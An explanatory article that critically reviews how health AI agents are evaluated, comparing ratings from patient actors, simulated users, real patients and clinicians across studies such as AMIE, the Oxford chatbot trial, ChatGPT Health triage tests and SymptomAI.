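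The format suits comparing user and expert ratings because the actor has a real conversation with the agent and can rate it, while clinicians grade the same consultation. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, published in August 2026, 15 professional actors played patients in 100 cases. They consulted AMIE by video, AMIE by text chat, and ten primary care physicians by video. Another 20 physicians then graded the consultations, along with the diagnoses and plans that AMIE or the physician submitted afterwards. For each case, the same grader assessed all three consultations.

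In one case, the patient is a 38-year-old woman who opens by describing a dull ache in her upper stomach. The actor playing her reveals some facts only if asked, including that she has taken ibuprofen almost daily for two weeks. The 20-point checklist awards one point for reviewing her medicines, two for recognising probable gastritis and one for stopping or reducing the ibuprofen. Holding facts back tests whether the agent asks about them. But one of the patient's own scripted questions is whether she can safely keep taking ibuprofen for her knee, so an agent that never asks about medicines may still learn that she takes it.

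AMIE by video earned 83% of the checklist points, and the physicians earned 68%. The actors saw much less difference between the two. The table compares the actors' ratings with the graders' on similar criteria, where 100 is the best possible score.

| Criterion | Actors: AMIE | Actors: physicians | Graders: AMIE | Graders: physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | 87 | 87 | 82 | 68 |
| Rapport or relationship | 81 | 82 | 80 | 69 |
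| Empathy | 76 | 69 | 82 | 71 |
| Explaining | 88 | 79 | 94 | 77 |

The graders' preference for AMIE was significant on all four criteria. The actors' preference was significant on only one of the four, explaining. Among the actors' 29 criteria, it was significant on only one other, how well the doctor or agent assessed the condition. The two groups' preferences on empathy were similar in size, so the difference in significance means little there. The groups do seem to differ on listening and rapport, because the actors had no preference on either.

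This resembles the result for the Personal Health Agent, but the test was much better because the actors playing patients had spoken to the agent themselves and the graders were physicians. The wording still differed between the two rating forms, and the actors' rapport item was a yes/no question. The physicians also saw the written diagnosis and plan, which may have influenced their view of the conversation.

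A reader of AMIE's consultations would miss how much the actors preferred video to text chat. They scored video at 88 for ease and convenience and text chat at 71. In 91% of their answers after video consultations, they said they would be happy to see AMIE again, compared with 74% after text chat. This preference would have been hard to infer from diagnostic accuracy alone, since AMIE's top diagnosis was correct in about 90% of cases by both text and video.

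Some conditions probably put the human physicians at a disadvantage. Because AMIE has no face, the physicians had to keep their cameras off to match it, which may have made it harder to build rapport. Blinding was incomplete because AMIE's synthetic voice sounds different from a person's.

The choice of cases also limits the findings. Actors can imitate stomach pain or a limp but not a rash, so the study left out skin problems. It also excluded children and routine follow-ups for chronic illness, which many users of a consumer agent would want to discuss. Actors also don't have the patient's worries. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), in which online participants acted out health scenarios with language models, warns that lower stakes may dampen emotional reactions. Google has also tested AMIE with real patients, but in text chat.

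### How closely simulated users resemble people

Actors are expensive, so most large tests use a language model as the patient. The most detailed comparisons of such models with people come from customer service. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulated users work through the same 165 airline and shop tasks with the same agent. They measured how often each group did certain things and compared the rates:

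similarity = 100 × 2 × (the lower rate) ÷ (the sum of both rates)

For example, 29.0% of people's messages were short, compared with 1.0% of those from the simulated user based on GPT-4o, which gives a similarity of 200 ÷ 30, or about 7. For polite messages, the shares were 15.3% for people and 49.0% for the simulated user, which gives a similarity of about 48.

An overall index for simulated users averages six scores out of 100: communication style, how much information they give at once, how they handle uncertainty, how they react to errors, how closely their ratings match people's, and how closely the agent's success rate with them matches its rate with people. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulated user scored 76.0. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model behind the 50 health personas, scored 74.7 overall but only 51.6 on communication style.

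These differences made the agent look better. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users, most of which were easier for it to help. A simulated customer opened with a full name, email address and order number, while a person might just say they needed help with a return.

The simulated users also gave higher ratings than people did. On a short scale, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness more than a point higher. This bias doesn't affect the ratings of the health scripts, which came from people. But the simulated user also determined when its needs were met, and if its standard was too low, it may have ended conversations that a real person would have continued or abandoned.

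Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. They kept GPT-4o as the shopping agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was 67.8% with GPT-4o in both roles, so using the same model as user and agent doesn't necessarily inflate the result. This is mildly reassuring about the health scripts, where Gemini models played both roles. That was true for all three health systems, so it can't easily explain why one of them did best.

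Simulated users can also make an agent look worse. On tasks where the agent failed all five attempts with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with a simulated user, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. These differences are partly statistical, because tasks picked for an extreme result in five attempts tend to give a less extreme one when repeated. That can't explain much of the drop from 60%, which is not an extreme result.

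The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The gap was wider among speakers aged 55 and over, at 52.1% and 33.4%. Results with the simulated user were also less predictive of the agent's success with AAVE speakers. An evaluator who tests a health agent only on simulated users who write standard English could miss such a gap.

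Both studies gave people assigned shopping or travel tasks, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to clinical conversations. The evidence from health care is more limited but similar. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, simulated users poorly predicted the results of real participants. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with real respondents who had the same total symptom score. The simulated patients answered more like an average patient and differed less from one another. Better prompts, larger models and published personas reduced the problem but did not remove it, although giving the model a real person's symptom profile helped. Fifty personas may therefore represent fewer than 50 distinct kinds of user. The health personas did contain varied data, even though one model generated the messages for all of them.

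*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared patients simulated by models with human actors in conversations about respiratory problems. The models reproduced the clinical content fairly well but differed from the actors in style, language and emotional expression. Matching the actors is a weak test of human-likeness, since they were following scripts.

### Checks that prove too little

Researchers often validate a simulated patient by checking whether it sticks to its profile. In *TherapyGym* (2026), a person read 40 simulated conversations and matched each one to the correct profile out of ten. This shows that the simulated patients were consistent, but one that recited its whole profile in the first message would also pass. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) lists such oversharing and too little variety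 as the two most common problems with simulated patients.

Consistency between interviews is still worth checking. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), a simulated patient described past psychotherapy in one interview and denied it in two others. The patient's profile didn't mention therapy, so the model had to invent an answer. A fuller profile would have prevented the contradiction. If the patient's answers differ like this between two agents being compared, the agents are no longer facing the same case.

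In that study, four of six clinicians rated the simulated patients "moderately" realistic. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental health chatbots, advises caution with such ratings because clinicians know how patients talk in therapy, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot. Real conversations between users and a health agent would be a better standard.

### Faults that simulation hides

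The most serious hidden fault is an agent's failure to get information from someone who doesn't volunteer it. *Think Like a Doctor* tests for this by giving its simulated patients a trait that makes them describe symptoms vaguely. Without a trait like this, a simulated patient may mention other medicines even if the agent never asks about them.

Simulation can also exaggerate the value of an agent's questions. A cooperative simulated user answers every question, whereas only one of ten participants directly answered the agent's questions in the second round of interviews by Sayres and colleagues. The Personal Health Agent's questions accounted for much of its lead among experts. Real users would have left some of those questions unanswered, but they would also have given the single agent less information. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

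Simulated users also don't get impatient. In the live coaching study, users cut short more than half of their conversations with the two agents that held back advice. A simulated user will wait three minutes for a reply and then thank the agent. Zhou and colleagues found that when an agent got something wrong, simulated users tended to change the subject politely, while people complained. If a health agent misreads a blood test, the simulated user may therefore stay pleasant to the end of the script, and a lay reader may take the user's thanks as a sign that the advice was good.

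Telling the model to behave more like a person can backfire. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings, some habits became more human, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Training may work better. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), specially trained simulators gave ratings closer to people's than ordinary prompted models did. The test used 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing, so it still needs to be repeated for health.

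Simulated users are still useful. The AMIE researchers used them to compare versions of the system during development and kept actors and physicians for the main study. An agent that misses a warning sign with a cooperative simulated patient has a real problem, and finding it this way takes little effort. A good result is much weaker evidence that the agent works well with real people. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. For the Personal Health Agent, this could mean asking people with diabetes or high blood pressure to talk to all three systems themselves, with the real waiting times.

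## Ratings from people with a health question of their own

People who ask an agent about their own health have worries and private knowledge that actors and simulated users lack. But researchers have little control over who takes part or what they bring up, and must protect participants from the agent's mistakes. These problems affected the ratings in three studies from 2026: the visit-preparation study, a trial of AMIE in a Boston clinic, and an evaluation of chatbots for rheumatic disease in Germany.

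### A structured agent against a plain chatbot

Tan and colleagues offered their agents to users of the Google Health app who wanted to prepare for a doctor's visit. Each person chose what they wanted help with, such as which questions to ask, and then chatted with an agent that also kept a "prep sheet" for the visit up to date. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three agents, which all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in their instructions. The control chatbot responded as it normally would, except that it had to keep to health topics and give no medical advice. The two structured agents worked through ten steps, including asking about the person's concerns, explaining what would probably happen at the visit and suggesting questions for the doctor. One of them was instructed to aim for replies of under 70 words. The two structured agents performed similarly,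 so the main analysis combines them.

Users answered five questions on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as positive. The three blinded clinicians graded up to 17 items per session on the same scale. A session counted as comprehensive only if it got a 4 or 5 for comprehensiveness at every step that applied, and the other clinical measures followed the same rule.

| Share of positive ratings | Control chatbot | Structured agents |
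|---|---|---|
| Users: felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Users: confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Users: confident of making the most of the visit | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Users: satisfied | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| Users: likely to use it again | 65.8% | 76.6% |
| Clinicians: comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Clinicians: fits the patient's situation and goals | 90.4% | 98.9% |
| Clinicians: appropriate | 91.6% | 93.7% |
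| Clinicians: safe | 96.4% | 93.7% |

All the differences except the last two are statistically significant, but the control group was small, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain. The 95% interval for the 17-point gain in feeling prepared runs from about 5 to 29 points, and the interval for comprehensiveness is about as wide.

The clinicians' preference has the same weakness as the coaching study. The clinicians graded five steps: gathering context, setting expectations, giving health information, suggesting questions and writing the summary. The structured agents had instructions for all five, but the control chatbot had instructions only for the summary. Part of the structured agents' lead therefore shows only that they followed their instructions. The users' ratings are better evidence here because a person can feel prepared whether or not the agent followed any particular steps.

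Clinicians rated the suggested questions about equally comprehensive for the structured agents (89.0%) and the control chatbot (88.5%), but users of the structured agents were much more confident about what to ask. One possible reason is that, according to the clinicians, the structured agents' questions fitted the patient's situation more often.

Average safety ratings were similarly high in both groups, as Tan and colleagues report, but the data can't rule out a modest loss of safety with the structured agents. Three of the 83 control sessions and 12 of the 189 structured ones got a 3 or lower on at least one safety item. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 8 percentage points worse for the structured agents to 3 points better. Most of the 12 evidently scored low on the safety item for gathering context, which asks whether the agent told a user with warning signs to seek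 care immediately.

Five sessions scored well on every measure of usefulness but fell short on safety or appropriateness. All five came from the agent with the shorter replies. With only five cases, this could be due to chance, but a developer choosing between the two versions would want to know about it, and the combined figure of 2.6% doesn't show it.

### Who was left to give a rating

The researchers assigned 5,960 people to an agent, but only 1,656 of them started a conversation. Further losses followed.

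| | Control chatbot | Structured agents |
|---|---|---|
| People who started | 321 | 1,335 |
| Conversations they started | 378 | 1,579 |
| Conversations in the analysis | 141 | 725 |
| Conversations that covered all the user's goals | 83 | 417 |
| Conversations that a clinician reviewed | 83 | 189 |
| Conversations that the user rated | 79 | 381 |

Most of the drop between the second and third rows comes from conversations that were empty or had nothing to do with health. Removing them can bias the comparison, because random assignment makes groups comparable only if researchers keep everyone they assigned, or lose people for reasons unrelated to the agent. The analysis included 50% of the people who started with a structured agent and 42% of those who started with the control chatbot. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time.

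The agents' behaviour may explain the gap. The standard structured agent had instructions to open by asking what type of doctor the user would see, which invites an answer about health. A user who says "hello" to a plain chatbot may write nothing more. If so, the control group kept mainly people who were keen enough to explain themselves without prompting, and the study may understate the benefit of structure, though it could also overstate it.

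The groups in the analysis differed in visit type, with specialist visits making up 35.2% of the structured agents' conversations and 22.7% of the control chatbot's. This difference is hard to interpret because a language model inferred the visit type from the conversation, and the structured agents were more likely to ask about it. When Tan and colleagues adjusted for visit type and other factors, the structured agents still had significantly higher ratings for feeling prepared, knowing what to ask and satisfaction, but not for the other two questions.

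Missing surveys also matter because users rated only 53% of the conversations in the analysis. Under the harsh assumption that everyone who didn't answer felt unprepared, the shares who felt prepared fall to 39% with the structured agents and 32% with the control chatbot, a 7-point gap that chance could explain. The truth is probably closer to the published 17-point gap, because many people ignore surveys for reasons unrelated to the agent. But readers who see only the published gap can't tell how much it depends on who replied.

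Clinicians reviewed only conversations that covered all the user's goals, which excluded the 42% that ended early. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the agents look better than they were, since some people may have left because of repetitive questions. Similar shares of users left early in both groups, so the comparison between them is less likely to be distorted. In a future study, clinicians could also review a random sample of unfinished conversations, because they can judge an agent's questions and advice up to the point where the user left.

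Self-selection began at recruitment, when *Introducing the new Plan for Care Fitbit Lab* (TingFitbit, 2025) invited a select number of users to opt in. Participants needed an Android phone and already used a health app, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than most patients.

In a hospital experiment in China covering more than 10,000 visits, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomly gave some outpatients access to a chatbot before their appointment. Only 17% of those with access used it. Use was higher among younger, male and employed patients and among first-time visitors.

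Chen and colleagues drew on hospital records and separate surveys, so they could compare everyone who was offered the chatbot with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they used it. This prevents keen users from distorting the comparison. In the surveys, patients with access were less satisfied with their visit to the doctor, although the estimates are imprecise. Ratings collected in the app straight after the chat would have missed this, because the visit hadn't happened yet.

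### Whether users and clinicians favoured the same sessions

Tan and colleagues conclude that helpfulness to users and clinical quality are independent dimensions. They base this on sessions that had both a user survey and a clinician's review. They paired each of the five survey questions with each of the 17 clinical items and calculated Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of ratings rank the sessions. It runs from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). Nearly all the correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3, and none was statistically significant.

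However, "not significant" here means that a correlation did not significantly exceed 0.30, Tan and colleagues' threshold for a moderate link. Researchers normally test whether a correlation differs from zero. A true correlation of 0.25 would almost never pass the 0.30 test, however many sessions the team collected.

The published text doesn't include the number of sessions with both ratings. If users rated the reviewed sessions as often as the others, there were about 145. With 145 sessions, an observed correlation of about 0.16 or more would be significant in an ordinary test against zero. The test against 0.30 requires about 0.42, even before the correction for testing many pairs. Users and clinicians could therefore have had modest but real agreement without any significant result.

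The ratings were also poorly suited to finding a link. Besides the many scores near the top, every summary got a 5 for safety, so the researchers couldn't calculate any correlation with that item. Only one clinician read each session, so the researchers also couldn't estimate how much random error had weakened the correlations. The study left out unfinished sessions, which probably removed many of the conversations that users and clinicians would both have disliked.

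Many of the pairs of user and clinician ratings had little reason to correlate. For example, a user might want to use the tool again whether or not the summary was complete. A more informative test would compare only a few closely matched pairs, such as the user's confidence about what to ask and the clinician's rating of the suggested questions.

The results therefore don't establish whether user and clinician ratings are related, though they make a strong correlation unlikely for most pairs of these particular ratings. This supports the researchers' advice to collect both, because an evaluator can infer little from a high user rating about what a clinician would think of the same session. Showing independence would require estimates close to zero with narrow margins of error. For a margin of ±0.1, a study would need about 390 sessions with both ratings, preferably with two or more clinicians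 rating each session.

Users and clinicians both favoured the structured agents in this study, even though their ratings were only weakly correlated across sessions. A 17-point gain on both measures would by itself produce a correlation of only about 0.03, because most of the variation is between sessions with the same agent. Users' ratings can therefore help to choose between two agents even when they don't help to find the bad conversations.

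Tan and colleagues say they chose the 0.30 threshold in advance, but readers can't confirm this from the public registration. Syfrah (2026), a website that reproduces entries from the trial registry, lists the first submission as April 2026, five months after the study began. The only primary outcome in the entry is the participants' own assessment of the experience, "such as satisfaction". Readers could have checked the claim if an entry with the threshold and the main pairs of items had been filed before the first conversation.

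### Patients at a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* took place in a primary care clinic between April and November 2025. Patients with an urgent care appointment in the next few days described their problem to AMIE by text. AMIE asked about their history and presented possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript. The study did not compare AMIE with a second agent.

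The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. Of the patients invited, 140 agreed by phone, 114 started a conversation, 100 finished it, and 98 of those attended their appointment. Participants had to use a laptop or desktop computer, which probably discouraged some older people. Over half of the clinic's urgent care visits were by people over 60, but 51% of the participants were under 50. Halfway through, the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because of delays, so the ratings cover two versions of the system.

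Eighty-nine of the 98 patients completed the survey after the chat. Three physicians from a panel of eight read each transcript, and the researchers used the median of their three scores. Patients and physicians answered four of the same questions, about addressing concerns, checking understanding, empathy and the patient's welfare. The physicians were more positive on all four. Their median score was the highest possible for addressing concerns in all 98 conversations and for empathy in 92.

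Part of this gap may arise because the middle of three physician scores leaves out a single low one, whereas a patient's low score counts in full. If each physician independently gave the top score 80% of the time, the middle score would be the top one in about 90% of conversations. Comparing patients with individual physicians would avoid this problem.

The physicians may also have rated the AI more generously than physicians with no connection to the project would have. The initials of all eight match those of study co-authors, and the physicians knew from the questions that they were rating an AI.

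A supervising physician watched each chat, then talked with the patient and corrected any errors before the patient filled in the survey, so patients may have given AMIE credit for the physician's help. If so, their opinion of AMIE alone was even lower, and the gap was wider than in the published scores. Researchers could collect the ratings before this discussion unless the patient needs urgent advice.

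Patients were least positive about trust. Fewer than half felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy, although most would be happy to use it again. Patient actors gave higher trust ratings in earlier AMIE studies. This difference is a good reason to ask real patients, since actors aren't sharing their own medical information.

### What a thumbs-up counts

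A like or dislike button is the easiest way to collect ratings from real users. In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) used one to evaluate ten chatbots, each for a different rheumatic disease. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, by then an old model, and had instructions to answer from German clinical guidelines. They gave 6,291 replies in five months.

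Users liked 2,481 of the replies (39.4%), disliked 190 (3.0%), and left 3,620 unrated. The headline figure of 92.9% is the share of likes among the 42.5% of replies that got a rating. If users had rated every reply, the share of likes could have been anywhere from 39% to 97%.

The unrated replies probably weren't a random selection. Users rated more often in longer sessions, so people who left after a poor first answer are probably underrepresented. One enthusiastic user can also "like" twenty replies. The chatbots had no user accounts, so the 1,534 sessions came from an unknown number of people, and the 2,671 ratings are not all independent opinions.

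Nobody knows who those people were. Rheumatologists at 13 centres handed out the links, and patient organisations promoted them in newsletters and on social media, so relatives or health professionals could easily have tried the chatbots. Some comments read as if a professional had written them. One commenter called a reply professionally accurate but wanted a paragraph comparing two types of scan, and another expected a mention of the paranasal sinuses. Well-informed patients write like this too, so the comments don't prove that professionals took part, but they are a reason to be careful about calling the likes "patient ratings".

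An optional questionnaire gives only indirect evidence about who clicked the rating buttons, because its answers don't establish whether the same people did both. Of the 602 people who completed it, 93.0% said they had a diagnosed rheumatic disease, but the researchers couldn't verify this. The questionnaire responses were less favorable than the likes, since only 67.3% of respondents found the AI's answers trustworthy. A like may mean that the reply was clear, or just that the user was grateful for it.

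Likes and dislikes are also a poor check for errors. A language model graded every reply and marked 6.0% of them, or about 377, as having major errors. Even if all 190 dislikes had gone to replies with major errors, about half of those replies would have received none. The error count depends on the model's grading, although its correctness scores agreed fairly well with those of two rheumatologists. When users clicked "dislike", their most common reason was a lack of detail.

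Thumbs-up data can still help a developer find replies that seem to lack detail or notice a sudden drop in ratings after an update. For an evaluation, it would be better to ask a random sample of users for a rating at the end of the session and report how many declined. A question about whether they are asking as a patient, a relative or a professional would take a few seconds to answer.

### Consent and excluded conditions

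Tan and colleagues and the AMIE team both obtained electronic consent with ethics board oversight. The ethics committee for the rheumatology study exempted it from approval, and users were notified that their data would be used for research. Whatever the formal requirement, people should know before they type anything whether a stranger may read it, whether that stranger works for the company, and whether anyone will see it soon enough to help.

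Both the visit-preparation study and the AMIE study excluded pregnant patients and people seeking help for mental health problems. Tan and colleagues also excluded sexually transmitted infections. These rules can reduce risk, but people don't always follow them. Participants in the visit-preparation study confirmed that they were eligible, yet 53 of the 919 otherwise usable conversations concerned an excluded condition. A language model flagged these conversations afterwards and a clinician checked them. Removing them from the analysis protects the results, but the participants have already received the agent's advice.

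During the chat, two patients in the AMIE study raised an excluded problem that differed from the reason on their appointment record. An agent therefore needs a safe response to excluded topics even if the study will discard the conversation. The exclusions also limit the findings, because a consumer product will get questions about pregnancy and depression from its first day.

### Privacy when experts read real conversations

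The AMIE team handled transcripts more carefully than the rheumatology team. A hospital employee removed identifying details by hand, following the US Safe Harbor standard, and a second person checked the result before it went to Google. In the rheumatology study, the researchers asked users not to enter personal data but did not automatically remove it from the text, and the system had no automatic deletion during the study.

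Asking users to withhold confidential information is a poor substitute for removing it later. In its help pages for the Google Health app, Google advises people not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Someone who follows this advice could leave out a medicine or symptom that a health agent needs to know about to answer safely.

Removing details can also hide errors from the experts. During one AMIE chat, the system described a patient's past surgery as upcoming, and the supervising physician corrected the error. Safe Harbor requires removing exact dates, so someone reading only the cleaned transcript might have missed the mistake. Replacing dates with intervals, such as "three weeks before the chat", would keep the order of events without revealing the day.

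### Supervision and what to do about danger

Each AMIE patient shared their screen on a video call with one of seven physicians, who kept their camera and microphone off during the chat. The physicians were to interrupt if there was an immediate concern about harm to the patient or others, serious distress related to the chat, or potential clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. The team first tried this with ten patients, then paused recruitment to review all the data.

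No supervisor stopped a chat, which is still compatible with a true stop rate of about 3%. But supervisors did speak up three times, once to correct the surgery date, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care. Without a physician on the call, nobody would have corrected AMIE's handling of urgency in two conversations. A study should report these smaller corrections alongside the formal stops, because they are often the best evidence of what could go wrong when people use the system at home.

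Constant supervision also changes what a study measures, because the patients knew that a physician was watching and may have been more cooperative as a result. Few developers could afford to have a physician supervise every conversation in a study of thousands. The AMIE paper describes a compromise at Alan Health, where a physician has to rate each of the chatbot's replies within 15 minutes. That is soon enough to correct most bad advice about medicines, but too late for an emergency such as a heart attack.

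Reviews weeks later can't protect the person in the conversation. In the rheumatology study, the automatic grader flagged 11 replies as potentially unsafe, and two rheumatologists agreed about one of them, which said that patients could receive cortisone under the skin during a flare. The study had no live monitoring and no procedure for passing urgent cases to a clinician. It also held no accounts or direct identifiers, which protected users' privacy but left the team no straightforward way to warn the person who received that reply.

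A reasonable solution is to store contact details separately, under a code that only a designated clinician can use. Automatic screening can move conversations with possible warning signs to the front of the queue so that a clinician can read them the same day. Before recruitment starts, the team should decide who contacts the participant, how quickly, and how many serious failures will pause the study. It should also record every such contact, because a call from a doctor will change the participant's answers in a follow-up survey.

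## Checking ratings against diagnoses, decisions and clinic visits

To find out whether a well-rated conversation left the user better off, researchers need a standard from outside the conversation, such as a known correct answer, a later diagnosis or a hospital record. Four studies from 2026 used such a standard, and their results give good reason not to rely on ratings alone.

### The Oxford trial

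In the randomised trial by Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, UK adults worked through medical scenarios ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain (Reuters, 2026). In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. Three groups discussed their scenario with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the control group used other sources. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

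| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. The university's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026), describes chatbots as less helpful than search engines, but the abstract's "no better" is the safer reading.

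The models alone were about 60 percentage points more accurate than the people using them at identifying conditions, but only about 12 points more accurate at choosing a course of action. Even when given the full scenario, the models alone got the action wrong in over 40% of cases. Better conversation could therefore have helped people identify the illness, but it would not have fixed most of the wrong decisions about where to go for care.

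Bean and colleagues describe three problems in the conversations. Users often didn't know what to tell the chatbot. The chatbots gave very different answers to slightly different wordings of the same question. They also mixed good and bad suggestions, and users struggled to tell which was which.

The last problem may help explain why simulated users predicted the results so poorly. A language model playing the patient describes its symptoms more fully than people do, and it also has medical knowledge. If the chatbot lists a migraine, a hangover and a brain haemorrhage as possible causes, the simulated user can probably pick out the likely one, while a lay person may settle on the most familiar.

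Unlike real patients, participants in the trial had all the relevant facts in writing, but they couldn't answer questions that the text didn't cover. The trial also used three models that newer ones have long since replaced. A current model may ask better questions, but only a repeat of the trial could show whether people using it make better decisions.

### The ChatGPT Health stress test

Within weeks of the launch of ChatGPT Health, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested its triage, or its judgement of how urgently someone needs care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, they reported that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed.

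The researchers wrote 60 short cases, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and whether someone played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to answer each of the 960 messages with one of four letters: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. Three physicians set the correct answers, and their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90.

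Only four of the 60 cases had D as their single correct answer, so the headline figure comes from 64 responses, 33 of which gave too low a level of urgency. The four cases cover two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each written once with test results and once without. ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. When a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health triaged these correctly in all 128 responses.

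The 51.6% rate is therefore a poor estimate for emergencies in general. Adding the later cases would lower the rate to 17%, but that figure depends just as much on which conditions the researchers chose. The asthma finding is more useful. ChatGPT Health identified an early sign of failing breathing but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

OpenAI objected to the study's format. Its spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually go, and Medical Economics reported the company's argument that users can normally answer follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued that their well-organised cases were a best case, since real users give incomplete information. Both arguments are plausible, but neither side tested the same cases in a real conversation, which would settle the matter.

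Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested part of OpenAI's objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They ran the 60 cases, without the 16 variations, on six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not on ChatGPT Health itself. They changed the wording of the question and the form of the answer. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four emergency cases.

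| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence score | 16.7% |
| Original | Model's own words | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Model's own words | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 20.8% |

Two language models acted as judges and converted the free-text answers into letters. Every answer they marked too low was a C ("within 24 to 48 hours"). These answers were typically advice to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if a blood sugar or ketone reading was high. The scale has no letter for "today", so the judges had to choose between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours". Adding a same-day category would improve the scale for future use.

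The reply makes a convincing case that the format affects the score, but it doesn't rule out real errors by the models. In every format, most responses rated the asthma case without test results as less urgent than the answer key did, as ChatGPT Health had. A physician who checked a sample of the answers thought same-day care was appropriate for that patient. If that is right, the answer key is wrong, but it is one physician's opinion against three. More physicians should judge the case before anyone treats it as a dangerous error or a false alarm.

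Asking a chatbot how sure it is doesn't help find such errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health's stated confidence did not predict whether its answer to a case was correct. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence on all 23 emergencies they under-triaged.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend conversations in which researchers write the patient's replies in advance, so that the agent can ask questions without a simulated user inventing the replies. This would be a fairer test of the agent, but it still wouldn't involve real users. About 60% of the free-text answers depended on something the patient had to check or report. Someone told to "go now if the reading is high" has to own a meter, use it and know what counts as high, and only a study with real users can show how often people manage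 that.

### SymptomAI and the diagnoses users reported

Breda and colleagues tested SymptomAI, an agent that ended each conversation with a list of possible diagnoses. The users were real people whose correct diagnoses weren't known, so the researchers compared the agent's suggestions with what health professionals later told the users. They randomly assigned Fitbit users to one of five versions of the agent. In the basic version, the user led the conversation with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Two versions worked through the standard questions of a medical history, and the other two chose their own questions.

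Three family physicians then reviewed 517 conversations whose users had reported a diagnosis:

1. Two of the physicians read the transcript, with SymptomAI's suggestions blacked out, and each wrote a list of five possible diagnoses.
2. The third physician ranked the two colleagues' lists and SymptomAI's list without knowing who had written which.
3. The third physician then saw the diagnosis the user had reported and marked where it appeared in each list.

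The physicians took turns in these roles. They ranked SymptomAI's list first in over half of the cases, compared with the third expected by chance. Its list was also more likely than a physician's to contain the reported diagnosis. When only one of the two lists contained it, that list was SymptomAI's about 72% of the time. The blinded rankings and the reported diagnoses therefore both favoured SymptomAI, which is encouraging for expert ratings of diagnostic lists.

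The comparison is somewhat unfair to the physicians, who had to work from questions the AI had chosen and couldn't ask their own or look anything up. They did about as well as SymptomAI when they felt confident in their lists, and its lead came from the cases where they were unsure. The blinding also seems to have ended early. Breda and colleagues describe the accuracy check as blinded, but they also report that they revealed SymptomAI's list to the third physician straight after the ranking. Matching a diagnosis to a list leaves less room for favouritism than ranking does, but a fourth physician could have done the accuracy check without that knowledge.

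The comparison between versions is stronger evidence, because participants were assigned to versions at random. All four versions that asked questions were significantly more accurate than the basic one. The reported diagnosis was in the top five in 77.5% of cases with the standard questions and 72.1% with the agent's own questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One of the versions that chose its own questions was a variant of the Wayfinding AI. Participants in the study by Sayres and colleagues showed no clear preference for using the Wayfinding AI again, so a developer who relied on that result could have missed a gain in accuracy.

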